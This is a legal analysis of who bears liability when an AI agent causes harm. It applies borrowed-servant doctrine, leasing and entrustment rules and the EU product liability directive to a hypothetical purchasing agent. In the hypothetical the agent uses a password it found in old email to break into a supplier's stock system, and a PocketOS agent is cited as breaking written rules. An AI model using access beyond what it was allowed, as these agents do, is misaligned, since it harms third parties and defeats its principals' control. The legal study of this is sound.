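An employer that lends out a worker must prove that responsibility has passed to the borrower. In *Catholic Child Welfare Society v Various Claimants* (2012), the UK Supreme Court said that the Lords had made this "almost impossible in practice" and might have meant to. The Lords gave later courts several matters to consider:

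- who engages the worker, pays him and can dismiss him
- who has authority to tell him how to do the work, whether or not they used it on the day
- who was responsible for preventing the particular careless act
- whether the worker agreed to the transfer, since nobody can change his employer without his consent

The hire contract in *Mersey Docks* stated that the driver was the stevedores' employee, but the board was still held liable. According to Brightmine's summary, terms between the lender and the hirer cannot affect liability to the injured person. Brightdesk's standard terms might likewise state that the customer is solely responsible for everything the software does. Tolland never agreed to those terms, so they would not defeat its claim, though they might let Brightdesk recover any damages it paid from Hale afterwards.

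Brightmine also notes that the stevedores would have been the employer if the accident had come from the way they used the crane. For example, if their foreman had ordered the driver to lift a load that the foreman knew was too heavy, the stevedores would have had trouble blaming the board.

### Two employers for one mistake

For about 180 years, English courts assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a single wrong. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005). A factory owner had hired a contractor to install air conditioning. The contractor subcontracted the ductwork to a second company, which borrowed a fitter and his mate from a third company that supplied only labour. The mate crawled through a section of duct, broke part of the fire sprinkler system and flooded the factory.

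The court held both the ductwork company and the labour supplier liable, but its two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who was "entitled, and in theory obliged," to stop the mate from crawling through the duct. Both the labour supplier's fitter, whom the mate was assisting, and the ductwork company's foreman could have stopped him, so each company had control through someone on site. May expected such an even division of control to be unusual. Lord Justice Rix thought control too narrow a test. He asked whether the mate was "so much a part of the work, business or organisation of both employers" that both should be liable for what he did. Since neither company was itself at fault, each had to pay half the damages.

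The UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in the 2012 case. A Catholic teaching order had sent brothers to teach at a boys' school that other organisations managed, and former pupils said that brothers had sexually abused them. The managers employed the brothers, who gave their earnings to the order. The order had no employment contract with them and paid them nothing. The court held the order liable as well, because it had directed the brothers to teach there to further its mission and under its rules of conduct.

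Other jurisdictions have also accepted that a worker can have two employers at once. In 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada held both the federal government and the United Church liable for assaults by a dormitory supervisor at a school they ran together. In the United States, under section 226 of the 1958 Restatement, one person can serve two masters in a single act if serving one does not mean abandoning the other.

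### Who controls Hale's software

In Hale's case there are two loans. Corvid makes its model available to Brightdesk, and Brightdesk makes the finished agent available to Hale. A typical division of control might look like this:

| | Corvid | Brightdesk | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains the model | Chooses which model to use | No control |
| Standing instructions | May impose rules on every customer | Writes the system prompt | Adds preferences if the product allows it |
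| Permissions | Little control | Decides which tools the agent can have | Connects its own email, records and payment accounts |
| Updates | Changes or retires the model | Changes the agent and may choose the model version | Usually has to accept them |
| Monitoring | May look for misuse across all customers | Keeps logs of each job | Sees the orders and any logs that Brightdesk shares |
| The task | No control | Limits the kinds of task on offer | Sets it |
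| Power to stop the agent | Can cut off Brightdesk's access to the model | Can suspend the agent for one customer or for all | Can halt a job or disconnect its accounts |

Brightdesk most resembles the harbour board. It built the agent, charges for its use and can withdraw it. Corvid is further from the work, much as the labour supplier was in *Viasystems*. But that supplier had a fitter in the factory who could have called the mate back. Corvid's servers process every step of Hale's orders, but no one at Corvid reads them.

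The UK Supreme Court's reasoning about the teaching order gives Corvid another argument. The Court of Appeal had compared the order to a professional organisation, which does not have to pay when one of its members does a job badly for someone else. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the order's business was teaching boys, not training teachers. Corvid could argue that its own business is training models and that it has no interest in oak chairs. The argument is weaker if Corvid earns money on every request, because it then profits from the work as well as the training.

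Under the Lords' approach, a court considering the break-in would focus on one act, the use of Tolland's password. All three companies could have prevented it: Hale by keeping its old email out of the software's reach, Brightdesk by blocking logins with any password the customer had not registered for the software, and Corvid through training. A court that used May's test would have to decide which of them was obliged to prevent it. A court that looked only for the company with the most control could easily reach the wrong answer, because the company that controls the most rows of the table may have had little to do with the password.

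### Whether a prompt is a signal or an order

Hale's instruction to "get the best price on oak chairs" resembles the directions in the older cases. Hale chose the result, as the stevedores chose the cargo, and the software worked out how to achieve it. Under *Mersey Docks*, choosing the result would not by itself make Hale the borrower.

But a prompt can convey much more than a whistle. Torrence's man could signal only when to hoist and when to lower. A Hale employee could type, "Use the password in the March email to see what Tolland charges other shops." That would be an order to commit the wrongful act, and Moody noted that even a passenger in a hired carriage can be liable for specifically directing the driver's carelessness. So whether a prompt is a signal or an order depends on its content and how closely it relates to the harm.

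Brightdesk might argue that all its customers have authority over how the software works, because they can type any instruction, including "never use a password you find", and authority counts even if the hirer never uses it. But the stevedores in Liverpool could also have shouted at the crane driver to slow down, and they had no right to make him obey. Hale's authority would similarly depend on whether the product put Hale's instructions above Brightdesk's when the two conflicted.

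It would also matter whether the software reliably did what Hale told it. The PocketOS agent broke clear written rules. A setting that makes unregistered logins impossible is better evidence of control than an instruction in a prompt forbidding them, so a court should give more weight to who could change the setting than to who wrote the prompt.

Gabison and Xian point out that an agent may surprise its principal even when the instructions are detailed, because the agent must interpret them. Hale could use this to argue that Corvid's model always interprets a prompt before the agent acts on it. But human workers also interpret their orders, and their employers remain responsible for what they do. The argument therefore helps Hale mainly when the model interprets an ordinary instruction in an unusual way.

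When a user states only a goal and the agent picks a harmful way to reach it, Yao would generally place liability on the developer or deployer that "constructed the agent's unconstrained capability space", meaning everything the agent could do. Yao compares the developer to a firm that gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. Hale is hard to place under this approach because it typed the request but also helped construct the capability space by connecting an email archive that contained a password.

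### Three versions of the purchasing agent

Suppose first that Hale uses the agent exactly as Brightdesk supplies it. Brightdesk hosts the software, writes the standing instructions and fixes the settings, and Hale only states what it wants to buy. This is close to *Mersey Docks*, and under the traditional test Brightdesk would probably remain the employer. Rix's test could make Hale liable too, because the software buys the stock that Hale sells, with Hale's money and in Hale's name, and so is as much a part of Hale's business as a human buyer would be. Corvid's liability would be the most doubtful of the three, because of the ways Corvid differs from the teaching order.

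The answer changes if Hale writes thirty pages of purchasing instructions, chooses the tools, turns off Brightdesk's approval step and has an employee watch the software's work on a screen. Hale then directs much of how the work is done, as the stevedore did with the ship's sailors. Brightdesk would have a better chance than the harbour board of proving that responsibility had passed to the borrower, especially if Hale had instructed the software to search old emails for anything useful about suppliers' prices. If the instructions dealt only with wood quality and delivery dates, they would be unrelated to the break-in, and Brightdesk could still be liable. A court that accepts dual liability might well hold both companies liable in either case.

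In the last version, Hale does not use Brightdesk. It downloads a model whose weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) Corvid has released to the public. Hale retrains the model on its own purchasing records and runs it on its own computers. Corvid cannot see what the software does, update it or turn it off. Hale would almost certainly be the only employer. Corvid would resemble a former employer that trained a clerk but is not liable for what she does after moving to Hale.

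The model's tendency to use other people's passwords could date from Corvid's original training, since retraining may not have removed it. Even then, Corvid would probably not be vicariously liable, because vicarious liability depends on a relationship that exists when the wrong occurs. Tolland would need to show that Corvid had released something dangerous, which is a claim about supplying a thing rather than lending a worker.

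These results could discourage a business from supervising its software. If each setting that Hale adjusts makes it look more like the employer, its lawyers may advise it to leave the settings alone, including those that would prevent accidents. Kolt describes a similar problem with the standard of care. Large developers may avoid building specialised agents if courts expect more of them than of general-purpose ones. The rule in *Mersey Docks* that unused authority still counts reduces the problem in Hale's case, because a business that chose not to switch on an available login block had as much control over logins as one that switched it on.

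### Shadow principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee of George Washington University argues that present agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with developers, the companies that design, build and market AI agents. This definition would include both Brightdesk and Corvid. Lee calls developers shadow principals because they have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over software that supposedly acts for its user. Lee argues that their presence undermines the aims of agency law, but would adapt the existing tools rather than abandon them.

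The borrowed servant doctrine already covers workers who answer to two businesses, so it may be enough for AI agents too. Developers have only partial influence over an agent, as Standard Oil had over the worker it lent, and the *Viasystems* court held that two companies with partial control can both be liable. Developers' influence also persists, which fits the cases because a lender that keeps control of a worker stays liable for him.

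The hidden part of the influence causes more trouble. Anyone on the *Susquehanna* could hear the whistle, and the winch operator could testify about whose orders he had followed. Hale cannot read Brightdesk's system prompt, and Brightdesk may not know how Corvid trained the model. The software's account of why it acted would be unreliable. A court could partly address this by making the lender prove that control passed to the borrower. Brightdesk would then have to produce its instructions and logs or lose the argument. Tolland would still need enough evidence to bring a claim against the right lender, which may be hard if it has never heard of Corvid.

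Other companies can influence an agent without controlling it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) also uses the term "shadow principals" but includes platform providers and advertisers. An advertiser that pays Brightdesk for a higher place in the software's rankings affects what Hale buys. The advertiser normally has no right to instruct or stop the software, so it would not be an employer under any of the borrowed servant tests.

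### Lior's search for the principal

Lior compares two ways to identify the principal behind an AI system. A court could look for whoever sent the system on the particular task, an approach Lior finds in Israel's agency statute. That would point to Hale. Or it could look for whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system, an approach Lior associates with the American Restatement. That could point to Brightdesk or Corvid.

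Lior prefers to identify the principal by asking who is able to guide the AI system. Unlike a human servant, an AI system has no private life between tasks and works for somebody from the moment it is switched on, so its continuing relationships are better evidence of who the principal is than any single task. Lior also wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of better training or insurance. The principal would vary from case to case, and Lior opposes a statute that names one in advance. The designer or trainer would usually be the principal early in a system's development, and the operator or owner would become more likely as its use spread.

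Lior gives the example of a security robot that runs over a small child while patrolling a shopping mall's car park. If the mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can watch it from a distance, the mall is probably the principal. The designer is also a principal if it knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software. Holding the designer liable seems right, but the child's family could sue it for negligence, without calling it a principal, because it ignored a known danger.

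In another example, a company adopts a hiring algorithm's discriminatory recommendations. Lior would treat the company as the only principal if it had helped choose what the algorithm measured. If the designer had built those measures in, the case for shared responsibility would be stronger. By the same reasoning, Hale would be more exposed to liability for a search strategy it wrote itself than for one that came with the product.

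When several companies qualify, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. If the break-in cost Tolland $60,000 and Brightdesk had gone out of business, Tolland could recover the full amount from Hale.

Lior supports this with rules on agents who have several principals, but they fit the problem poorly. The Restatement provision Lior cites covers people who jointly appoint an agent for the same transaction, but Hale and Corvid did not jointly appoint anyone. The Louisiana and French codes make joint principals liable to their agent, not to strangers whom the agent injures. *Viasystems* and the Canadian school case are closer precedents because both courts held two organisations liable to an outsider for one person's wrong.

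### One model and thousands of borrowers

The main weakness of the comparison is that the crane driver worked for one hirer at a time, whereas Corvid's model may be working for thousands of businesses at once. While the driver was loading for the stevedores, the harbour board could have told him to obey their foreman in everything without affecting its other customers.

A court could treat each running copy of the software as a separate worker. The copy that handles Hale's order has Hale's instructions and records and no other job, so it is easy to tell whose work it is doing. Giving Hale control of how the copy works is much harder, because every copy depends on the same training and Corvid cannot let Hale change the shared model without changing it for everyone else. Hale could get the exclusive control that Moody described only if Corvid gave it a separate version. A court that insisted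 on exclusive control might therefore never release the supplier of a shared model from liability, even when the customer's own configuration caused most of the harm. Dual liability avoids that result, which is a good reason to prefer it for AI.

Sharing a model also changes the size of the risk. Suppose 10,000 businesses use Corvid's model and each year one in a thousand has an accident costing $60,000. Corvid would face ten claims, or $600,000, and could cover them by charging each business another $60 a year. This is ordinary loss-spreading, and it favours making Corvid liable. But a flaw in a shared model, unlike one winch operator's carelessness, can appear in many places at once. If the same flaw caused accidents at a tenth of the businesses in one week, the claims would total $60 million.

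Corvid can also correct a flaw for every customer with one update, which no lender of human workers could do. Such updates also make it harder for a borrower to know what it has borrowed. Hale might test the agent carefully in March and base its instructions on the results, then in April be using a new version of the model that treats passwords differently. Before deciding who had control of the break-in, a court would have to find out which version was running that day, who chose it and whether anyone told Hale.

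## Leased, licensed and entrusted models and tools

A court that treats Hale's software as a borrowed worker has to reason as if the software were a person. The 2006 Restatement instead calls a program a tool, and separate rules cover tools that one party owns and another uses, such as rented trucks, borrowed cars and hired machinery. The owner is generally not liable for the user's carelessness. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour drops it on a passer-by, the passer-by cannot sue the man just because he owns the ladder.

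Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, mostly for cars and for businesses that rent out equipment. Whether an exception could apply to Brightdesk or Corvid depends partly on what those companies hand over to Hale.

### What the user receives

Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted, governs leases of goods. New York's version, in the State Senate's *Definitions and Index of Definitions*, defines a lease as "a transfer of the right to possession and use of goods" for a limited time in return for payment. Goods are movable things, excluding "general intangibles". An official comment reproduced by the Maine Legislature classes software as a general intangible for the purposes of Article 9, which covers loans secured on property, and Article 2A borrows Article 9's definition of the term. Article 9 makes an exception for some programs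 embedded in goods, as the Wisconsin Legislature's text shows. The program that runs a washing machine is an example.

Bailment is an older and looser idea. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, defines it as a transfer of possession "but not title or use", as when a driver leaves a car in a commercial garage. Many lawyers also apply the term to hired goods, which the customer may use. Both definitions require someone to take possession of another person's property.

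| Arrangement | What Hale receives | Lease under Article 2A? | Bailment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale sends requests to a model on Corvid's or Brightdesk's servers | Answers and actions | No | No |
| Hale downloads a model's weights | A copy, with permission to use it | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hale rents a warehouse robot for a year | The machine itself | Yes | Yes, in the wider sense |
| Hale's agent calls another company's freight-booking tool | A booking | No | No |

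Most businesses use AI agents through hosted access, so they never hold anything they could return. The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar difficulty in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), where a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid. A repairer can keep a car until the owner pays, but the court held that this right depends on possession, and that nobody can possess an electronic database in the sense the right requires.

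Downloaded weights are a closer case, because Hale has a file on its own computers. But Corvid still has the original, and Hale's copy comes with a licence, which is permission to do things that copyright or a contract would otherwise forbid. Some American courts, including a federal appeals court in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), have applied the Code's rules on sales to software even though it is intangible. A company that paid for two years' use of a copy of a model could therefore argue that it had something like a lease.

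The robot is the only clear lease in the table. If it plans its movements using a model on a remote server, the deal is a "hybrid lease" under New York's statute, which means it combines a lease of goods with services or a licence. The lease rules would apply at least to the machine.

A business that regularly leases out a type of goods normally promises that they are fit for ordinary use, unless the contract excludes that promise. Hale would get that promise with the robot. For the hosted purchasing agent, Hale would have to rely on Brightdesk's contract or persuade a court to apply the same rule by analogy. Anyone outside these contracts, such as Tolland or a driver injured by the robot, would have to rely on tort law.

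### Negligent entrustment

Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who supplies a movable thing can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court applied this rule to a store that had sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The supplier is liable for their own carelessness in handing the thing over, so this is not vicarious liability.

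A company that rented Hale the robot could be liable on this basis if Hale had told it that untrained teenagers would operate the machine. The section is hard to apply to hosted software because it covers a "chattel", meaning a movable piece of property, and only physical harm. Tolland, which lost two days of orders when the purchasing software crashed its stock system, would have to ask a court to extend the same reasoning to an ordinary negligence claim.

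The reasoning itself suits hosting quite well. Brightdesk decides every day whether to keep serving Hale, so it has more chances to refuse than a store, which has only one with a drunk customer. Suppose Hale turns off every approval step, and two suppliers complain to Brightdesk that Hale's agent has entered their private systems. Brightdesk would then have reason to know that Hale was a dangerous user, and it would still be supplying the tool if it continued the service.

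Hale also entrusts things to the software, such as its email archive and payment account. Section 390, on negligent entrustment, concerns entrusting something to another person who is incompetent to use it. If the software is a tool, Hale has only connected one tool to another, and the question is whether Hale did so carelessly. Some businesses whose accounts agents access have started to protect themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking AI agents that log in with its customers' credentials. On October 13 the bank warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent those credentials.

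The rule has a more basic limit. It depends on whether the user was unfit, but a fault in an AI agent's software can cause an accident even when the user is careful.

### Defects in rented goods

In *Cintrone v. Hertz* (1965), a worker was injured in a truck that his employer had leased from Hertz, and he said the brakes had failed. New Jersey's Supreme Court let him pursue a claim against Hertz without proving carelessness. Five years later, in *Price v. Shell Oil*, California's Supreme Court applied strict liability to a company that had leased out a gasoline truck with a defective ladder. Most American courts now treat businesses that regularly rent out goods much like businesses that sell them.

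Judges gave several reasons for this. A rental business puts the goods into circulation and can inspect them between customers. It can also press the manufacturer for safer goods and spread the cost of accidents across its prices. A customer who rents a truck for a week is less able than a buyer to find a hidden fault.

These reasons apply strongly to Brightdesk, which chose Corvid's model, can test the agent before each release and charges thousands of customers. Hale cannot inspect the model at all. The reasons apply less well to a cloud company that runs whatever model a customer selects, since it may know little about that model. The main legal obstacle to claims by injured people is that American courts have not settled whether hosted software is a "product".

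Courts usually make an exception for a lessor that only provides finance. Suppose Hale chooses a robot from a manufacturer, and a bank buys it and leases it to Hale. Article 2A calls this a finance lease if, among other things, the lessor "does not select, manufacture, or supply the goods". In *Nath v. National Equipment Leasing* (1981), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability on a finance lessor. Such a company has no special knowledge of the machine and little influence over its design.

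A lender that paid for Brightdesk's servers would have the same excuse. Brightdesk could not claim that excuse by calling itself a mere channel for Corvid's model, because Brightdesk selected the model and supplied the agent.

### Car owners and rental companies

Some states go further and make a car's owner pay for the driver's negligence, even if the car had no defect and the owner had no reason to distrust the driver. Under Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 1920, an owner who voluntarily lets someone else drive is liable if that person drives carelessly. The court reasoned that cars are dangerous enough to justify holding whoever allows them onto the road responsible. The owner is also easier to identify than the driver and more likely to have insurance.

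New York and several other states reach a similar result through owner-consent statutes, which make a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving it with permission. Some states, including California, cap that liability.

Florida's courts have extended the doctrine to golf carts and farm tractors. An AI-controlled forklift could plausibly be next, because it is heavy, moves among people and can kill them. Software that makes purchases is much less like a car. It can cause expensive damage, but so can a spreadsheet, and Florida does not hold a spreadsheet's owner liable for its users' mistakes.

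Even if a court extended the doctrine to software, it might not help Tolland, because the owner is liable only if the driver was negligent. If Hale is the driver and Brightdesk the owner, Tolland would first have to prove that Hale had used the software carelessly. If Hale had acted as a reasonable business would, Brightdesk would not be liable under the doctrine. To avoid this result, a court would have to treat the software as the driver, and it would then need a standard for judging the software's conduct, just as it would under vicarious liability.

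Owner liability was expensive for rental and leasing companies, and several carmakers' finance companies stopped leasing cars in New York because of it. In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, codified as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. It overrides state law that would make a company liable for harm during a rental "by reason of being the owner of the vehicle". The protection applies only if the company is in the business of renting or leasing vehicles and neither it nor an affiliate was negligent or committed a crime. States can still require rental companies to carry insurance.

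In *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the Graves Amendment was constitutional and overrode Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine. A rental company that gives a sound car to a qualified driver is therefore not liable if the driver speeds and causes a crash. It can still be liable for renting out a car whose brakes it knew were failing.

### Whether hosting a model is like renting out a car

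The Graves Amendment applies only to motor vehicles, but its distinction between owning a thing and doing something wrong with it could be useful for AI. A company hosting a model might argue that it resembles a car rental company because it supplies the same model to everyone and each customer decides how to use it, so it would be unfair to hold the company liable every time a customer's use causes harm.

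A rental company usually learns about a crash afterwards. A company that hosts a model can do more during each use:

- **It can watch.** If forty customers report that the model has used passwords it found in old emails, the host has reason to expect another break-in. It may have promised business customers not to read their data, but it can still act on complaints and automated warnings.
- **It can update the model.** A rental company cannot repair a car's brakes while a customer is driving. A host can change the software overnight, so a delay of three months after learning of a fault needs some explanation.
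- **It can withdraw the model.** A host can stop the service as soon as it learns that the agent has entered someone else's system.

Having these powers does not by itself make the host liable. Many rental cars contain trackers, and some companies can disable a car remotely, but that does not make those companies the drivers. The powers do give the host more opportunities to be careless, and under a rule like the Graves Amendment, the negligence exception would often remove its protection.

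The host also runs the model. When Hale types an instruction, the calculations that choose each step take place on someone else's servers. In this respect hosted AI is more like a taxi than a rental car, because the passenger names a destination and the company drives. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on criminal law, Krook (2026) describes the developer as a "third person in the room" because its safeguards and system prompts limit what the agent does for each user.

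However, Hale has more influence over the agent than a passenger has over a taxi driver. If Hale's employee orders the agent to use Tolland's password, Corvid's ownership of the model should matter little. If Hale asks only for the best price and the model uses the password without being told to, the taxi comparison fits better. A company that publishes its model's weights has even less control than a car rental company, because the rental company gets the car back.

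Developers might still ask Congress for an AI version of the Graves Amendment. It would have little effect at present, because no general rule in American law makes a company liable for an AI agent's acts simply because it owns the software. An exception for negligence would also preserve Tolland's main claim.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has approached the problem through product liability, which depends more on who manufactured a product than on who owns it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026.

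The classification problems under American leasing law mostly disappear under the European Union directive. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), it does not matter whether a customer stores the software on a device or uses it through the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Brightdesk built a volunteer's free program into its product, Brightdesk, not the volunteer, would be liable for defects in the program. Corvid might not qualify for the exclusion just by publishing weights at no charge, because a company can give something away as part of its business.

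Brightdesk could count as the manufacturer of the agent, and Corvid as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in Corvid's model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. Corvid would have a defence if it proved that the defect came from Brightdesk's design or from instructions Brightdesk gave Corvid. A seller that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer.

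Hale would become a manufacturer if it bought an agent, substantially modified it outside Brightdesk's control and offered it to its own customers, but not if it only used the agent as supplied. As a manufacturer, it could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

The directive also covers some of the outside tools that an agent calls. If Brightdesk presents a freight-booking service as part of its product, it can be liable for a defect in that service. Brightdesk does not become liable merely because its product technically allows Hale to connect a service of its own.

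In Europe, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a product probably became defective after they sold it. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a failure to provide an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The powers that make a host look less like a car rental company can therefore directly affect its liability.

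A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider the product's ability to keep learning, and under a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm." That goes against the common argument that nobody could have predicted what an AI agent did. The manufacturer still has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. But that test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so once researchers had found the fault in similar models, Corvid would have trouble using the defence for later accidents.

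Claimants also get help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant material, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

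The directive is much narrower in the types of harm it covers. Only human beings can be compensated, and only for certain losses:

| Harm caused by a defective AI agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A robot breaks a delivery driver's arm | Yes |
| A chatbot causes medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| A home assistant deletes someone's only copies of family photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
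| The same assistant deletes a freelancer's invoices | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A purchasing agent buys 900 unwanted chairs | No, because the loss is only financial |
| An agent crashes Tolland's stock system | No, because Tolland is a company |

The rental businesses that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion would also have had no claim under these rules. ActuIA says the same of money a customer loses when an agent misuses bank credentials. For a typical business agent that buys, pays and sends emails, the directive therefore changes less than its broad definition of a product suggests. National law may still allow other claims.

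Countries must also pass legislation to implement a directive, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, which may prevent some harm but does not replace a rule that compensates victims.

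### The United States and England

American courts have no equivalent definition. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property, but lets courts include other things whose distribution and use are similar enough. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants were safe to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app. She said such claims could be based on defects in the app's design, but not on the ideas expressed in its conversations.

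That distinction would favour treating Hale's software as a product, since Tolland's complaint is about what the agent did, not any idea it expressed. Brightdesk would answer that it sells a service. Tolland would also face the general American rule that product liability does not cover purely financial losses.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing product and tort law mostly fits AI agents and needs only specific adjustments. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its maker's design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

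This would help claimants, who would not need to propose a better way of training Corvid's model. But it fits the usual meaning of the term less well, because a cracked bottle differs from the others on the production line, while every copy of a model trained on poor data has the same fault. The comparison works best when a developer departed from its own plan, for instance by including files it had meant to remove.

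English law also relies mainly on existing rules. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the six lawyers who wrote it. The statement gives its authors' view of the law and does not bind courts. It concludes that ordinary contract and tort law will govern most cases. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that this position barely changed from the earlier draft, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the authors saw no need for a special AI liability regime.

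On this view, people who develop or use AI are generally liable only if they were negligent or broke a contract. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability without fault for physical harm from defective products. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, it is unclear how the Act applies to IT systems, and the Law Commission has been considering whether to recommend changes.

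Corvid would be better off in England than in the EU if its model injured someone in an unexpected way. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. The EU's recital is nearly the opposite on unexpected behaviour, but it applies only to the types of harm the directive covers. Tolland would not have an easy claim for its lost orders under either system. In English law, a party that carelessly causes another a purely financial loss normally has to compensate them only if the two have a special relationship, which usually involves a contract.

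Some British politicians are less satisfied with the existing law. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed liability and redress among the gaps in the country's AI rules. The taskforce's statement does not really contradict this, because a court may be able to decide every case under existing law and still leave some victims without compensation.

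### Who supplies the tools

In employment law, ownership of tools is also evidence of whether a worker is an employee. Section 220 of the 1958 Restatement lists ten factors for courts to consider, including whether the employer or the worker supplies the "instrumentalities, tools, and the place of work". The sculptor James Earl Reid used his own tools, which counted as evidence that he was an independent contractor.

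The Restatement's comments explain why ownership of tools is evidence of whether someone is an employee. Someone using an employer's equipment, especially valuable equipment, normally expects to follow the employer's directions about it, while someone who brings their own is more likely to be running a separate business. This evidence isn't conclusive, since many mechanics and chefs who own their tools are plainly employees.

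Suppose a buyer at Hale pays $20 a month for a personal AI agent, connects it to her work email and lets it compare suppliers and draft orders. Using her own software does not make her a contractor if Hale still sets her hours, pays her a salary and directs her work. The low price also makes the traditional test of who supplies the tools less informative. A worker who supplies a $50,000 machine has probably invested in a business, but a $20 subscription does not show such an investment, even though it may do half of a buyer's job.

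If this agent breaks into Tolland's stock system, Tolland can argue that the buyer was careless in giving the agent access to her whole mailbox and leaving it unsupervised, and that Hale is vicariously liable for her carelessness. This argument does not require Tolland to prove that the agent was Hale's employee. Courts have long held employers liable for accidents that employees cause while driving their own cars on work errands. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce also said in its draft that employers can be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI.

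Hale could rely on section 239 of the 1958 Restatement, which protects an employer from liability when an employee carelessly uses a "substantially different kind" of tool from the one the employer authorized, or a tool that both understand the employer has no right to control. Hale would say that it gave the buyer an email account and a stock database, not permission to use software that acts by itself. Tolland would say that the agent was just a faster way to do the same research. Hale's argument is fairly good if the agent could log in to other systems and spend money without asking the buyer, but poor if it only sorted quotations into a table.

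Hale would lose much of that protection if its managers knew that buyers were using personal agents and said nothing, because their silence could amount to permission. Tolland could also claim that Hale was careless to leave its email open to software it had never checked. Enforcing a ban, for example by blocking unknown programs from the mail system, would give Hale much better evidence than a sentence in the staff handbook. If Hale paid the $20 and told the buyer what the agent could do, it could no longer say that she had used an unauthorized tool, even though the subscription was still in her name.

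## Who pays when the agent owns nothing

A person harmed by a human agent can usually sue both the agent and the business she acts for, and the business can sometimes sue the agent too. Hale's purchasing software owns nothing and can't be sued, so any compensation has to come from one of the companies in the chain, some of which may have very little money.

### What a human agent's liability does

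When a careless clerk pays damages, the money helps compensate the person she injured, and the prospect of paying gives her a reason to be careful.

Her employer can also recover its losses from her. The leading case is *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1957. A lorry driver had reversed in a yard and knocked down his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 from the company, whose insurers paid and then sued the son in the company's name without asking the company. All the judges held that an employee's contract includes a duty to take care. They also held, by three votes to two, that it did not include an implied promise that the employer's insurance would protect him. The decision is still good law, according to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*. If a clerk carelessly ordered 900 unwanted chairs, her English employer could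 therefore sue her for the $24,300 it lost reselling them, but Hale has no such claim against its software.

Outsiders can also sometimes recover from a human agent who had no authority. Under section 6.10 of the 2006 Restatement, someone who makes a contract for a principal without the power to do so implicitly promises the other side that she has it. Suppose Tolland expected a profit of $20 on each of the 1,000 chairs. If a court held that Hale was not bound, Tolland could sue the clerk for that $20,000, even if she honestly believed she had authority. She would not be liable if Hale ratified the order, if she had told Tolland she was not promising that she had authority, or if Tolland knew she lacked it.

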